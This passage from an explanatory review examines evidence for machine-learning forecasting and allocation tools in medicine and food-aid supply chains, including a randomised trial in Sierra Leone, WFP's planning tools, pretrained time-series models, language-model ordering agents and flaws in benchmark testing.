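That left too little data for a separate model of each clinic, so the researchers trained one random forest for medicines and another for medical supplies, each on data from all the clinics. If well-documented rural clinics use more malaria medicine in the rainy season, the model can apply that pattern to rural clinics with few records. On held-out data, the random forests were more accurate than the three-month average, a linear model and neural networks.

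Poorer areas tend to have worse records, so the forecasts could be least reliable where people need the medicine most. The researchers therefore made a second, simpler estimate for every clinic:

demand = people the clinic serves × share who are women or children × average use per eligible person

The researchers estimated how many people each clinic serves from satellite images, travel times and population maps. If a clinic serves 5,000 people, 30% are eligible and each uses 0.1 boxes a quarter, the clinic's estimated use is 150 boxes a quarter. The researchers then added artificial records containing these estimates to the training data, a technique called a catalytic prior. If a clinic has years of good records, they outweigh the artificial ones, but the forecast for a clinic with few records stays close to the population estimate.

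These choices suit routine supply better than emergencies. A month with an outbreak is likely to have very high consumption or a stockout, and the researchers removed both from the training data. The population estimate also doesn't change during an outbreak. Finally, the model was trained on figures up to January 2023, but the medicine reached clinics in July, so the data would not have included an outbreak that began in March.

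### From forecast to allocation

For each product, an optimiser looks for the allocation with the lowest expected unmet demand. At each clinic, unmet demand is

max(demand − stock already there − allocation, 0)

The optimiser adds this up over all clinics and allocates no more than the central stores hold. Because demand is uncertain, it averages the result over many possible demand levels drawn from the forecast.

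Suppose clinic A will probably need 100 boxes and has 40, while clinic B will probably need 60 and has 20. Their expected gaps are 60 and 40 boxes. If the agency has 120 boxes and the two forecasts are equally uncertain, the best plan is to fill both gaps and split the 20 spare boxes equally, giving A 70 and B 50. With only 80 boxes, A gets 50 and B gets 30. In each case both clinics are equally likely to run out, so moving a box from one to the other would not help.

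Decision-aware learning trains a forecasting model to be most accurate where errors would do the most harm, whereas an ordinary model is trained to be equally accurate everywhere. If a hospital has 500 boxes of a medicine and needs about 100, a forecast that is off by 50 doesn't affect the allocation. The same error at a health post with 10 boxes could leave patients without medicine.

The exact method would rerun the optimiser over and over during training, which was too slow for more than a thousand facilities. Chung and colleagues used an approximation that gives each training record a weight, w:

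extra unmet demand ≈ w × forecast error

The weight is how much the allocation changes when the forecast changes, multiplied by how much unmet demand changes when the allocation changes. This simplifies to giving extra weight to facilities that would probably run short. The researchers find those facilities by training an ordinary forest and running the optimiser on its forecasts. They then train the forest again with the new weights.

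Before the field trial, they tested the system on past data, assuming stock was scarce. The table below converts their percentages into unmet demand relative to the full system.

| Method | Unmet demand |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1 |
| Full system without decision-aware training | 1.05 |
| Sharing stock by population | 1.4 |
| Three-month average with an optimiser | 8 |
| Old Excel tool | about 50 |

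Decision-aware training made only a small difference. The old tool also relied on a three-month average, so most of its disadvantage probably came from how it divided the stock, not from its forecasts. Dividing stock by population did surprisingly well, although it uses no consumption records. These ratios are rough because the test treated recorded consumption as demand, but they suggest much of the improvement did not require machine learning.

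### The trial

The government chose five of the country's 16 districts at random to use the system for the second-quarter allocation of 2023. The other 11 kept the old method. Officials could overrule the system but rarely did. Its recommendations overlapped with the actual allocations by 89% to 100%, depending on the district.

Chung and colleagues compared 312 facilities in the five treated districts with 746 in the other 11, from the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2023. They used synthetic difference-in-differences. The ordinary version of this method compares changes over time in two groups. If average consumption rose from 100 to 125 boxes in the treated districts and from 100 to 105 in the others, the estimated effect would be 20 boxes. That estimate is misleading if consumption was already changing at different rates in the two groups. The synthetic version gives more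 weight to some control facilities and some earlier quarters, so that consumption in the two groups moves in parallel before the trial.

By this method, the system raised consumption of the products it allocated by 19%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 34%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the government randomised whole districts but the analysis treats each facility as a separate unit. A malaria outbreak or a road repair in one of the five districts could affect dozens of facilities at once.

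Two checks make such a coincidence less likely. Consumption also rose by 21% when the researchers compared only neighbouring facilities on opposite sides of a district border, all within 15 kilometres of it. The increase was 18% when the control group was products that the agency still allocated by other methods. A local outbreak or road repair would often affect both sets of products.

The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. To combine 36 products, the researchers measured consumption in standard deviations, and the main effect was 0.116. The estimated effect of following the recommendations was almost the same, 0.115, which they converted to 37% by averaging the percentage changes of individual products. Rarely used products inflate that average. By the same conversion, 0.116 standard deviations would be about 13% of average consumption for adult paracetamol tablets,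 but over 100% for asthma inhalers, because most clinics use hardly any inhalers.

The treated districts also received whatever stock was left after the government had supplied the others. Chung and colleagues say that officials had fixed the total supply and the control districts' amounts beforehand, so the system could not affect how much the treated districts received. But if the remainder was larger than usual, consumption could have risen under any method of allocation. The people who built and introduced the system also evaluated it, so an independent replication would be valuable.

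Consumption rose by 36% at hospitals and larger health centres. At smaller health posts, which made up about 80% of the facilities, the estimated increase was 10% and not statistically significant. More medicine may not help if a post has too few staff. On one visit, the researchers found a small post closed for two days in a row.

The number of stockouts fell by 4.6%, which was not statistically significant either. The system is not designed to reduce this number, because five patients or 500 may be turned away because of one stockout.

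The government extended the system to the whole country from the third quarter of 2023. It made no allocation in the fourth quarter, because donors had not supplied enough medicine.

### Does higher consumption mean less unmet demand?

Clinics record the medicine they hand out but not the patients they turn away, so nobody could measure unmet demand directly. The researchers relied on a simple identity:

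demand = consumption + unmet demand

If patients ask for 1,000 boxes and consumption rises from 700 to 800, unmet demand must fall from 300 to 200.

This identity fails if staff hand out medicine that patients don't need. Otherwise, Chung and colleagues prove, it holds even when staff ration scarce medicine. The researchers found no sign of over-dispensing, though they had only monthly totals to check. When they allowed for some, the estimated increase fell from 19% to 16%. Clinics may also replace one medicine with another, but when the researchers grouped such products together, they still estimated increases of 18% to 20%.

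A more basic problem is that demand may change. If people hear that a clinic has medicine again, more of them may come, and consumption can rise even if just as many leave without medicine. That would still be a benefit, because more people would be treated. But in an outbreak, consumption and the number of people who leave without medicine can both rise simply because more people are ill. Higher consumption would then be evidence of better supply only when compared with consumption in an area facing a similar outbreak.

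### The earlier estimate

*Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, by Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022), tested an earlier version of the system on past data. That version left 1.3% of demand unmet, compared with 15% for the Excel tool. The test covered eight medicines over a single month, and only three of them were among the 36 products in the later trial. Unmet demand also varied widely between facilities, averaging 13% in one group of ten that received large allocations.

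The 19% rise in consumption in the trial doesn't confirm that the system nearly eliminated unmet demand, because we don't know how much demand was unmet at the start. If it was 15%, reducing it to 1.3% would raise consumption by about 16%, which is close to the trial's result. If it was 42%, the same as the share of requests that went unfilled, a 19% rise in consumption would reduce it only to 31%. Requests are not the same as demand, so the share of unfilled requests doesn't settle the true figure.

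### Project Last Mile

An earlier project in Sierra Leone, Project Last Mile, was inspired by Coca-Cola's supply chain. It began work there in 2018 with USAID funding and built software to digitise supply records so that clinics could receive more frequent and better-targeted deliveries. Chung and colleagues report that by 2023 it had reached 15 government hospitals and 103 other facilities, about 8% of the total. They attribute this limited reach to logistical difficulties.

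The machine-learning system spread faster partly because it required less of clinics. It used data they already reported, kept the quarterly deliveries and produced files in the same format as the old tool. But because deliveries stayed quarterly, a clinic hit by an outbreak just after one may still wait months for the next. Project Last Mile was trying to fix that harder problem. Its 8% figure measures coverage, not how well the software worked in the clinics that had it.

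Chung and colleagues report that their system costs $30 a month to run, for a server. That figure excludes the cost of the years of research behind the system and of the government databases it depends on. A country without such databases would have to build them first, much as Project Last Mile tried to do.

### What Optimus and SCOUT do

WFP's two main planning tools deal mostly with what to buy and how to move it. Optimus plans a single operation by choosing which foods to put in rations, where to buy them and which routes to use, given the budget, delivery times and nutritional needs. It might replace one food with a cheaper one that provides the same nutrients, or switch to a local supplier if imports would arrive too late. WFP says staff have used it in 44 operations.

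SCOUT works on a larger scale, planning what WFP should buy, when to buy it and where to store it before the food reaches the countries that need it. For example, it can recommend buying grain soon after a harvest, when prices are low. Lindell developed forecasts with the SCOUT team but tested them on past data, so the study doesn't show whether they improved deliveries.

The savings that WFP staff report for these tools vary widely in size and scope:

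- *UN World Food Programme*, a paper on WFP's use of analytics, puts the savings from its data-driven planning as a whole at more than $150 million.
- WFP's head of innovation, Bernhard Kowatsch, credited Optimus with $50 million in an interview with Root (2023), in *How the World Food Programme is using AI*.
- The Optimus project page reports savings of $273,000 in Haiti in 2023.
- WFP says that SCOUT saved $2 million in 2024, by replanning the supply of one commodity in West Africa, and $4.2 million in 2025.

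WFP expects SCOUT to save more than $25 million a year once it is used worldwide, but this depends on the early results holding for other foods and regions. IPS News reports an estimate of over $50 million in the coming years.

These tools can also improve aid in ways that raise its cost. In Bangladesh, WFP used an Optimus analysis to argue that refugees needed fortified cereals, and donors agreed to increase cash aid by $0.50 per person per month. The increase improved people's diets, which would not be counted if the tool were judged only on savings.

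### How to calculate a saving

WFP's *Supplemental reporting on efficiency gains in 2025* defines a cost saving as a reduction in the money needed to achieve a given outcome. Such a saving is hard to measure because it depends on what WFP would have spent otherwise.

Suppose an operation needs 1,000 tonnes of maize. Last year's plan would cost $500,000, and the tool finds one that costs $450,000, an apparent saving of $50,000. But if prices have changed and, without the tool, an experienced planner would have found a plan costing $460,000, the tool has saved only $10,000. If a flood then closes the cheaper route and WFP has to fly the food in, the tool may have saved nothing.

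The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimated saving. In slides for its executive board, WFP compared the cost and calories of alternative food baskets with a baseline from which planners had already removed canned food and some of the salt. The same alternatives would probably have shown a larger saving against the original basket. WFP changed its baseline for currency exchange in 2024 to give a more accurate figure, according to its *Supplemental reporting on efficiency gains in 2024*. WFP's project page for SCOUT gives the total saving but not the plan used as the baseline.

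Even if SCOUT's reported savings are accurate, they are small for WFP, which received $9.8 billion in 2024. They equal about 1% of the efficiency gains WFP reported that year and 2% of those in 2025. Neither SCOUT nor Optimus was among the ten largest sources of savings in either year. A new road in South Sudan, which let trucks replace aircraft, saved $10.5 million in 2025, more than SCOUT saved in two years.

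### Use in country offices

WFP commissioned an outside team to evaluate its supply chain strategy. The team interviewed more than 250 people and studied six countries in detail. In its December report (WFP, 2025), the team lists seven platforms meant to support cost-efficient decisions, including Optimus and SCOUT. It found no comprehensive evidence of savings yet, because WFP had introduced or piloted several of the platforms only recently.

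The evaluators cite savings of $3.2 million and more than 10,000 working hours from digital tools in 2024. The $3.2 million figure comes from an internal WFP report on supply chain planning, so it doesn't independently confirm WFP's claims.

In a statistical model of WFP's food delivery costs, the strength of a country's own systems and its exposure to outside risks had the most influence. Delivery became more efficient between 2019 and 2022, but from 2023 more frequent major crises reversed the improvement. A fall in costs after a country office adopts a tool could therefore reflect a calmer year rather than the tool's effect.

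The evaluators found no task the platforms failed to cover, but staff had little guidance on what to do when the platforms recommended different plans. SCOUT might recommend buying early because prices are low, Optimus might suggest a different food, and a third might recommend the option with lower carbon emissions. Senior managers in each country then had to decide which goal mattered most.

Poor data were another obstacle. WFP's programme staff and supply chain staff record food distributions in separate systems. According to a presentation from the Cairo regional office, up to 25% of entries might not match. If one system shows 100 tonnes in a warehouse and the other shows that a partner has already handed out 20 of them, an optimiser using the first will plan with 20 tonnes that are no longer there. A newer platform resolves most conflicts automatically, but staff still spend many hours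 on the rest.

Country offices often kept their own Excel sheets because the central systems were slow, required complicated approvals or did not show enough detail. The evaluators attribute this to headquarters designing the tools mainly for compliance and accountability, while country offices need to respond and deliver quickly. The spreadsheets help in the short term, but staff have to reconcile them with the official records after a response. Until they do, any tool that relies on the official records may be using the wrong figures.

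### Few results from sudden emergencies

Most of the measured results come from routine supply or long-running programmes.

| Use | Setting | Reported result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone's medicine system | Routine supply | 19% higher consumption | Randomised trial |
| SCOUT in West Africa, 2024–25 | Mainly long-running programmes | $6.2 million saved | WFP's estimate |
| SCOUT in West Africa, 2023 | Threatened break in a nutrition programme | Helped avoid a month's interruption for 270,000 people | WFP's account |
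| Optimus in Haiti, 2023 | Protracted emergency | $273,000 saved | WFP's estimate |
| Optimus in Afghanistan, Ethiopia and Ukraine | Protracted and sudden emergencies | Part of the $50 million total | Statement by a WFP manager |

WFP's most relevant claim for sudden emergencies is that SCOUT cuts emergency supply planning from two weeks to one day. Faster planning could help even if the plan is no cheaper, because staff can revise it as roads close or needs change. But the claim covers only planning time, so it doesn't mean that food still at sea will arrive 13 days sooner.

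A tool set up to minimise cost may also be wrong for a sudden emergency. The evaluators found that country offices usually put cost first but switched to speed in a sudden emergency, as in Gaza. An optimiser can also put speed first, for example by choosing the fastest plan within a budget, but only if someone changes its settings and supplies current delivery times.

Staff and local contacts also affected how well country offices responded. In 2023, Chad's office coped well with a sudden crisis, partly because it already had a supply chain team from its long-running emergency work. Offices in Türkiye and the Philippines had shifted towards development work and struggled to find the right staff when disasters hit. International staff sent in during emergencies often knew the technical systems, but not the local companies and partner organisations they needed to work with.

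## Can pretrained or continually updated models close the gap?

A relief agency that opens a new operation has no local records to train a model on. Pretrained forecasting models could help because they need no local training. After a disaster, an agency's older records may no longer apply, and models that keep updating while in use could help with that. In tests so far, both kinds of model can improve forecasts once a change shows up in the data, but neither predicts the change beforehand.

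### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

A pretrained model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed when an agency gives it a new series. Chen and Wang (2026) explain in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that many of these models weight past observations differently depending on recent history, so their forecasts can still respond to the new series.

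Chronos, a model from Amazon, rescales the series and rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels, which it treats like words in a sentence. It estimates how likely each level is to come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the series and repeats until the end of the forecast period. Doing this 100 times gives 100 possible futures, and the value that 90 of them fall below at a given time step is the 90% quantile forecast for that step.

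The patterns come from pretraining. TimeGPT, from the company Nixtla, was trained on more than 100 billion data points from areas such as finance, healthcare and web traffic. This training can help a model continue a seasonal pattern after only a few cycles. But Chen and Wang caution that using recent history in this way does not by itself specify how the underlying process changes over time.

### Changes of scale and sudden jumps

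Many pretrained models normalise the recent window of data. They subtract its mean, m, divide by its standard deviation, s, make a forecast in those units and then reverse the calculation:

f(x) = s × g((x − m)/s) + m

Here x is the window and g is the trained network. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, show that multiplying every value in the window by a positive number a and adding b changes the forecast in the same way:

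f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

A hospital that uses ten times as much medicine as a clinic, in the same pattern, therefore gets forecasts ten times as large. This removes the ceiling that limits decision trees. If a refugee camp doubles in size and stays that size, the forecasts will adjust as the new figures fill the window.

However, normalising helps only after demand has begun to rise, as with the scaled model for the flooded shop. If a flood raises a clinic's weekly demand from 100 boxes to 900, the first week's forecast will still be about 100.

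The second week is also difficult. If the window now holds seven weeks of exactly 100 boxes and one of 900, normalising makes it identical to a window with seven weeks of 100 and one of 110, because both are a flat line followed by a single step. A model that forecasts 102 after the small step must therefore forecast 260 after the large one, adding a fifth of the increase to 100 in each case. In real records, ordinary variation before the step would show how unusual it was. The model would still have to predict whether the increase will last from patterns in its training data, which may include many brief sales promotions and few floods.

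### Economic forecasts through COVID-19

*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested seven versions of three pretrained models on New Zealand's economic growth from 1999 to 2024. Each quarter, the models received the data up to that point and forecast the next quarter's annual growth rate. The table gives average errors for service industries, in percentage points.

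| Method | 2017–19 | 2020–22 | 2023 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last figure | 0.33 | 5.11 | 0.89 |
| ARIMA | 0.27 | 5.00 | 1.24 |
| TimeGPT-1 | 0.38 | 4.4 | 2.16 |
| Moirai (base version) | 0.11 | 1.65 | 0.65 |

Salesforce's pretrained model Moirai had about a third of the error of a simple method that repeats the last figure, both before and during the pandemic. But its error grew fifteenfold during the pandemic, about as much as the simple method's. Its lead in that period is not statistically significant, because the period covers only 12 quarters. The researchers also acknowledge that the models may have been pretrained on these series.

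Several models held up better than the older methods during the pandemic, but Jetwiriyanon and colleagues found small biases afterwards. Forecasts overshot just after the shock subsided, and the ranges around them stayed too wide. TimeGPT did much worse than repeating the last figure. The researchers say the biases can last for the first few quarters after a shock and suggest correcting them with new data. A clinic that reports monthly would need several months to collect even a few observations, which is soon enough to revise next year's budget but too late to decide what to send after an earthquake.

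### Six models on newly collected data

*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) compared six pretrained models on vehicle counts at a junction in the Romanian city of Iași, hourly electricity use in Poland, and the price of a fund that tracks the US stock market. The first two datasets were newly collected.

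The models did best on electricity, which has strong daily and weekly patterns. Three of them had errors of about 4% when forecasting the next 12 hours, compared with 14% for ARIMA. Over the next four weeks, Chronos-2 had an error of 6.4%, compared with 19% for ARIMA. This is good evidence that pretraining can replace local training when demand follows a regular pattern. For the next day's share price, however, the best pretrained model was no better than a simple rule that adds a small trend to today's price. Demand in the first days of an emergency may also lack a regular pattern, so the electricity results may not apply then.

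These models also need a fair amount of history as input, even though they need no training on it. Chronos-2's error on the Polish data fell from 6.7% to 4.4% as its input grew from 120 hourly figures to 624. A clinic would need ten years to collect 120 monthly figures, and the clinics in Sierra Leone had at most 37.

Some of the models were also badly overconfident. In forecasts of traffic over the next half hour, ranges that should have missed 20% of the actual values missed 93% for TimesFM and 76% for Moirai-2.0. The miss rates for Chronos-2 and another model, TiRex, were within six percentage points of 20%. An agency that used the first two models' ranges to set safety stock could badly underestimate its risk of running out. Michael and colleagues did not test how the models recover from a shock or how many observations recovery takes.

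### Large errors during transitions

An average can hide the errors that matter most. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three pretrained models on road speeds in the San Francisco Bay Area. Forecasts an hour ahead were off by about 3 miles per hour on average, but the error was little more than 1 when traffic flowed freely and 11 during transitions between free flow and congestion.

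The models' 90% prediction ranges contained as few as 55% of actual traffic speeds during transitions. Traffic then tends either to stay near 65 miles per hour or to drop below 20, but the models forecast something in between. Widening the ranges automatically after each miss raised coverage by only about one percentage point. Combining the forecasts with past outcomes at the same place after similar speeds raised the worst model's coverage from 55% to 71%.

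Relief planners face similar either-or situations. If a bridge will be either open or closed, a forecast of half the usual deliveries is wrong in both cases. The correction that worked for traffic would require records of earlier closures.

Bishi and his co-authors tested whether standard measures of distribution shift can warn of such failures. They compared Chronos-2 and TimesFM in nine settings, such as weekdays against weekends, and found that errors stayed the same or fell in seven. Of the three shifts tested on San Diego traffic counts, the weekend data looked the least different from the comparison data, but Chronos-2's error rose by 29% at weekends and TimesFM's by 8%. A simple historical average was more accurate than either model.

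Normalising helps explain the mismatch. It removes a change in the overall level of traffic, which a standard measure counts as a large shift, but leaves a change in the pattern over the day. An alarm based on that measure could alert an agency to a doubling of demand that the model handles well, yet miss a change in pattern that makes the model's forecasts badly wrong.

More recent data did not solve the problem. Instacart responded to panic buying by training on a shorter history, but cutting the models' input to the latest 24 hours made their weekend errors worse. The researchers also updated Chronos-2 slightly on each new window, which improved a measure of weekday forecast quality by 13% but increased its average weekend error by 6%.

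Models trained on data that included weekends did much better. Switching to the historical average at weekends also helped, because the calendar shows when to switch. An agency can likewise declare an emergency and switch models by hand, without waiting for new data, but it needs a suitable model to switch to.

### Updating without known outcomes

Ordinary retraining has to wait until outcomes are known. Hao and colleagues, whose delivery model did poorly when they moved it to new supply chains, propose a method that creates provisional answers in the meantime:

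1. The program makes several copies of the model, each with slightly different parameters.
2. Each copy predicts whether an order will be late, and the program treats the majority answer as correct.
3. The main model changes its parameters to agree more closely with the majority.
4. After a batch of orders, the program makes new copies of the updated model and starts again.

If six of eight copies predict that an order will arrive on time, the model learns to predict punctual delivery for similar orders. This is useful if the majority is usually right. But after a bridge collapses, most copies may share an outdated assumption, and the update would reinforce it. The researchers therefore advise rejecting any update that worsens predictions on a separate set of orders. This check requires known outcomes, which are scarce early in an emergency.

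The researchers used the earlier half of each new dataset to adapt the model, which for USAID was about 1,700 shipments. An agency sending 20 shipments a day would need about 12 weeks to collect that many. They did not test the method with fewer shipments, so the minimum is unknown. They also compared only the original and final models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the provisional answers.

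Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for late and punctual orders, reached 83% on the USAID data but stayed below 60% in the other two supply chains. Guessing would score 50%. The method predicts delays but not how much people will need. It might help a long-running programme choose which shipments to track closely, but a team responding to an earthquake could not wait to collect this much data.

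### Reweighting forecasts of food donations

*FoodRL* uses another kind of updating, which changes the weights given to different forecasts. It predicts monthly donations to two US food banks, one on each coast, by combining up to 252 forecasts from methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, trained on different periods of past data. The program groups similar forecasts, averages each group and weights the averages. It learns by trial and error which weights work best, given recent trends, the forecasts themselves and the previous weights.

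Suppose one group forecasts 6 million pounds of food and another forecasts 5 million. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give a combined forecast of 5.7 million. If the first group has been too high lately, the program might reverse the weights, which gives 5.3 million. Because the weights add up to 1, the result can't be higher than the highest forecast or lower than the lowest, so it can't show a surge that none of the groups predicted.

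The table compares the program's errors at the East Coast food bank with those of a plain average of all the forecasts.

| Change in donations | Plain average | FoodRL |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme increase | 41.2% | 41.7% |
| Moderate increase | 7.6% | 7.7% |
| Slight change | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| Moderate decline | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Extreme decline | 12.6% | 7.7% |

Overall, the program's error was 9.8%, compared with 11.4% for the plain average. At the West Coast food bank, the difference was small and not statistically significant. The table's figure for extreme increases seems to come from a single month, since the study reports no spread around it.

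The program is best at forecasting declines, which is useful because a food bank that expects fewer donations can buy food or appeal for more. But it predicts only supply, so it cannot show how many more people will ask for help after a hurricane. The study estimates that the better forecasts are equivalent to about 1.66 million additional meals a year, though they can only help food banks waste less food and share it out better, not bring in more.

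With monthly data, the program needs at least one full month after a shock before it can adjust the weights. That may be soon enough for the next purchasing plan, but not for deciding where to send food in the first week. The researchers have built a prototype for a pilot at the East Coast food bank.

### Language models as supply planners

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also manage stock directly. In each period, it receives the stock level, past demand and any relevant news, then decides how much to order. It could act on a written flood warning before new demand figures arrive.

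Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested this approach on 1,320 inventory problems, which included sudden changes in demand and orders that never arrived. Each problem began with no stock and only five past demand figures. On a profit-based score where higher is better, a standard stock formula scored 0.445, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 0.494, and Gemini given the formula's recommendation 0.538. The language model was better at detecting lost orders and sudden changes in demand, though it sometimes mistook random variation for a real change. The formula was better at accounting for goods still on their way.

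In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, letting a participant make the final decision raised the score of the combined formula and model further, from 0.482 to 0.534. When participants only gave the model general guidance every four periods, the score was 0.464. This supports leaving the final order to a planner, although the participants were not relief staff. The simulation also showed full demand even when stock ran out, so it avoided the problem of censored demand.

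Language models can be unreliable even when their average results are good. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had them play the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which four firms in a supply chain order from one another (*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, 2026). With the best model and settings, costs were up to 80% lower than student teams' costs. But when the researchers ran the same game 30 times with GPT-5 mini, the average cost was 3,927 and the highest was 8,644. Asking a model the same question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not make its orders more stable.

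Further training on simulated supply chains helped, as did limiting each agent's budget. The budget limit prevented panic orders, which cut GPT-5 mini's average costs by 25%. But in an emergency, the same limit could block a large order that a clinic needs.

Another option is to have the language model write an ordering rule in advance. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes one that GPT-5.6 Sol produced. The rule estimates how much stock will be left when a new order arrives, then orders enough to reach a target, with an adjustment for uncertainty and a maximum order size. A fixed rule gives the same order for the same inputs, and staff can check it before a crisis. But the program sets the target by simulation, and if the simulation uses ordinary demand, the target may be far too low in a flood.

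*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) tested newer but small models, including GPT-6 Luna, in a supply chain where a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods. The models met at least 94% of customer demand in every game, but a rule that passed each customer's order up the chain met all of it. The models' orders were also erratic. With the fire, the variance of the supplier's production orders was 85 to 179 times that of customer demand, depending on the model.

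When Amar reran the fire games with GPT-6 Luna under identical conditions, this measure changed by a factor of up to 17. In some of the other games, technical failures kept a model from returning an answer, and the program recorded an order of zero. A relief agency would need a failed connection to trigger an alert or a backup rule so that it doesn't leave a clinic without a delivery.

*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) uses larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, in a design that reduces this noise. Each model runs all four firms in a supply chain through six scenarios with different warnings or notices. The program reuses a model's earlier answers as long as the prompts are identical. Every scenario therefore has the same stock and past orders on the day the warnings first differ, so differences in earlier decisions don't affect the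 comparison of the model's responses that day.

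## What do current tests leave out?

Researchers often test forecasting and stock-control methods on a few public sales datasets. A good score shows that a method can handle promotions, holidays and slow-selling products. But these datasets cover few emergencies, and researchers sometimes remove the data from those. Humanitarian researchers often have no demand data, so they simulate it. Agencies also review predictive models, but much of that review concerns documentation and ethics.

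### Retail data without a shock

The M5 data cover Walmart's sales from 2011 to 2016, so they contain no pandemic, but researchers still rely on them. *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing*, from July 2026, reports tests on 30,490 M5 series and 2,845 products from Corporación Favorita, the Ecuadorian supermarket company. Its method splits sales into a steady level and short-lived spikes. To forecast a spike, it needs a calendar of coming promotions and of the days when shoppers receive US food benefits. Without one, it forecasts only the steady level, so it can't forecast a spike caused by a flood, which no calendar lists in advance.

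The results also show that the choice of score can hide a weakness. On the M5 data, the method held 84% less safety stock than a tuned boosted-tree model at the same planned service level, but it ran out more often during promotional spikes. It lowered total costs only if holding a unit cost more than about 20% as much as running short of one. In the earlier antibiotic example, a leftover box cost the pharmacy 25% as much as a missing one, so the pharmacy might benefit slightly. For the clinic the figure was about 1%, so the method would raise its costs, even though a test that scored only safety stock would favour the method for both.

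### The earthquake in the Favorita data

The Favorita data do include a disaster, the major earthquake that struck Ecuador in April 2016. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023), in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, used the company's sales to test a neural network that learns how much to order. The network is trained by replaying past sales, calculating what its orders would have cost, and adjusting it to lower that cost. They kept 170 weeks of sales, from January 2013 to early April 2016, and dropped everything later because the earthquake might have distorted it.

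Leaving out the earthquake weeks was sensible for a study of whether the network orders better than rules based on the newsvendor model when demand changes with the seasons and over time. The study found that it does. An earthquake affects many products and shops at once, so although the test used 32,768 series, those weeks would have shown only how each method coped with a single event. A method that happened to hold extra stock that month could have performed best by luck.

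But the study can't show how the network would have behaved in an emergency. It might have ordered too little in the first week, or kept ordering too much after demand fell back. The simpler rules might have done better or worse. The researchers cut all later sales, so their data exclude both any surge and the recovery.

Alvo and colleagues also removed other difficulties common in emergencies. They left out every series in which at least 10% of weeks had no sales, because the shelves might have been empty, and all perishable products, because shops would probably restock those more than once a week. This brought recorded sales closer to demand but, as in the contraceptive study, removed the empty shelves that a relief planner has to deal with. They also had no data on delivery times, so they assigned each series a fixed one at random. They expect variable delivery times would make little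 difference, but a disaster can delay every product at once.

Even when researchers keep the emergency weeks in a test, an average over all weeks can hide how a model performed in them. The invented example below compares two models over 104 weeks. A shop's customers want about 100 boxes a week in 100 of those weeks, and 900 a week during a four-week flood.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error in ordinary weeks | 10% | 13% |
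| Forecast in flood weeks | 100 boxes | 630 boxes |
| Shortfall in flood weeks | 800 boxes | 270 boxes |
| Error in flood weeks | 89% | 30% |
| Average error over all weeks | 13.0% | 13.7% |

Model A has the better average percentage error, but it would leave the shop with almost three times the shortage during the flood. Its average is better because the percentage error of a forecast that is too low can't exceed 100%, however large the surge.

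### Pretrained models that may have seen the answers

A backtest is fair only if the model was not trained on the outcomes it has to predict. Pretrained models learn from so many time series that this is hard to check. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets that the developers of 22 such models used for training or testing. Only about 24 of the datasets (6%) had not been used to train any of the models.

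Some datasets also circulate under several names. One set of electricity records appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL", so a developer can easily test a model on its own training data without noticing. Meyer and colleagues cite cases in which such overlaps improved test scores by more than 50%. M5 and Favorita are public too, so a buyer can't assume they were left out of a model's pretraining data.

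A model can also gain an unfair advantage from training data that are correlated with the test data. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model forecast metro journeys in Madrid without any metro data. Its average error was 439 when its training data on buses, roads and trains stopped before the test period, and 248 when those data continued through it.

They then ran a similar experiment on the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast the S&P 500, a US index they had left out of the training. One version learned from the other indices up to December 2019, and another up to December 2020. Until 1 May 2020, the average error was 217 for the first version and 190 for the second. After that, they were almost equally accurate.

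Tests of a pretrained model could be misleading even when they use records that no outsider has seen. Suppose a health ministry tests a model on its clinics' records from 2020. If the model was trained on other countries' hospital data for that year, it may already reflect when demand rose and fell. It would then appear to predict a pandemic that it would have missed at the time.

The same doubt applies to Moirai, the pretrained model that did well on New Zealand's economy during COVID-19. Even if its training data left out New Zealand's figures, it may have included those of other countries. Meyer and colleagues say the size of this effect in real pretrained models is largely unknown.

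Developers often describe a forecast from a pretrained model as "zero-shot". *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this means only that nobody retrained the model on the target series. A language model asked to forecast sales for March 2020 may have learned about the lockdowns from its training text. Other systems search stored files for similar series when they make a forecast, and those files might include records from after the forecast date. Kong and colleagues want developers to publish the contents and indexing dates of such files.

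A developer can also make a model look better by choosing which datasets to test it on. Meyer and colleagues cite a study in which 46% of the models would have ranked first on at least one selection of just four datasets.

### Simulated and fictional disasters

Jin, whose program decides which relief warehouses to open, says that most other studies of humanitarian supply chains also use simulated data. In Jin's tests, demand at each site started at 1,200 to 2,000 kits and then changed over 100 time steps in one of three ways:

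- In a **random walk**, demand changes by a random percentage at each step. It grows by 2% on average, with a standard deviation of 10%.
- In a **Poisson process**, demand rises by a random number of kits at each step, 30 on average, and never falls.
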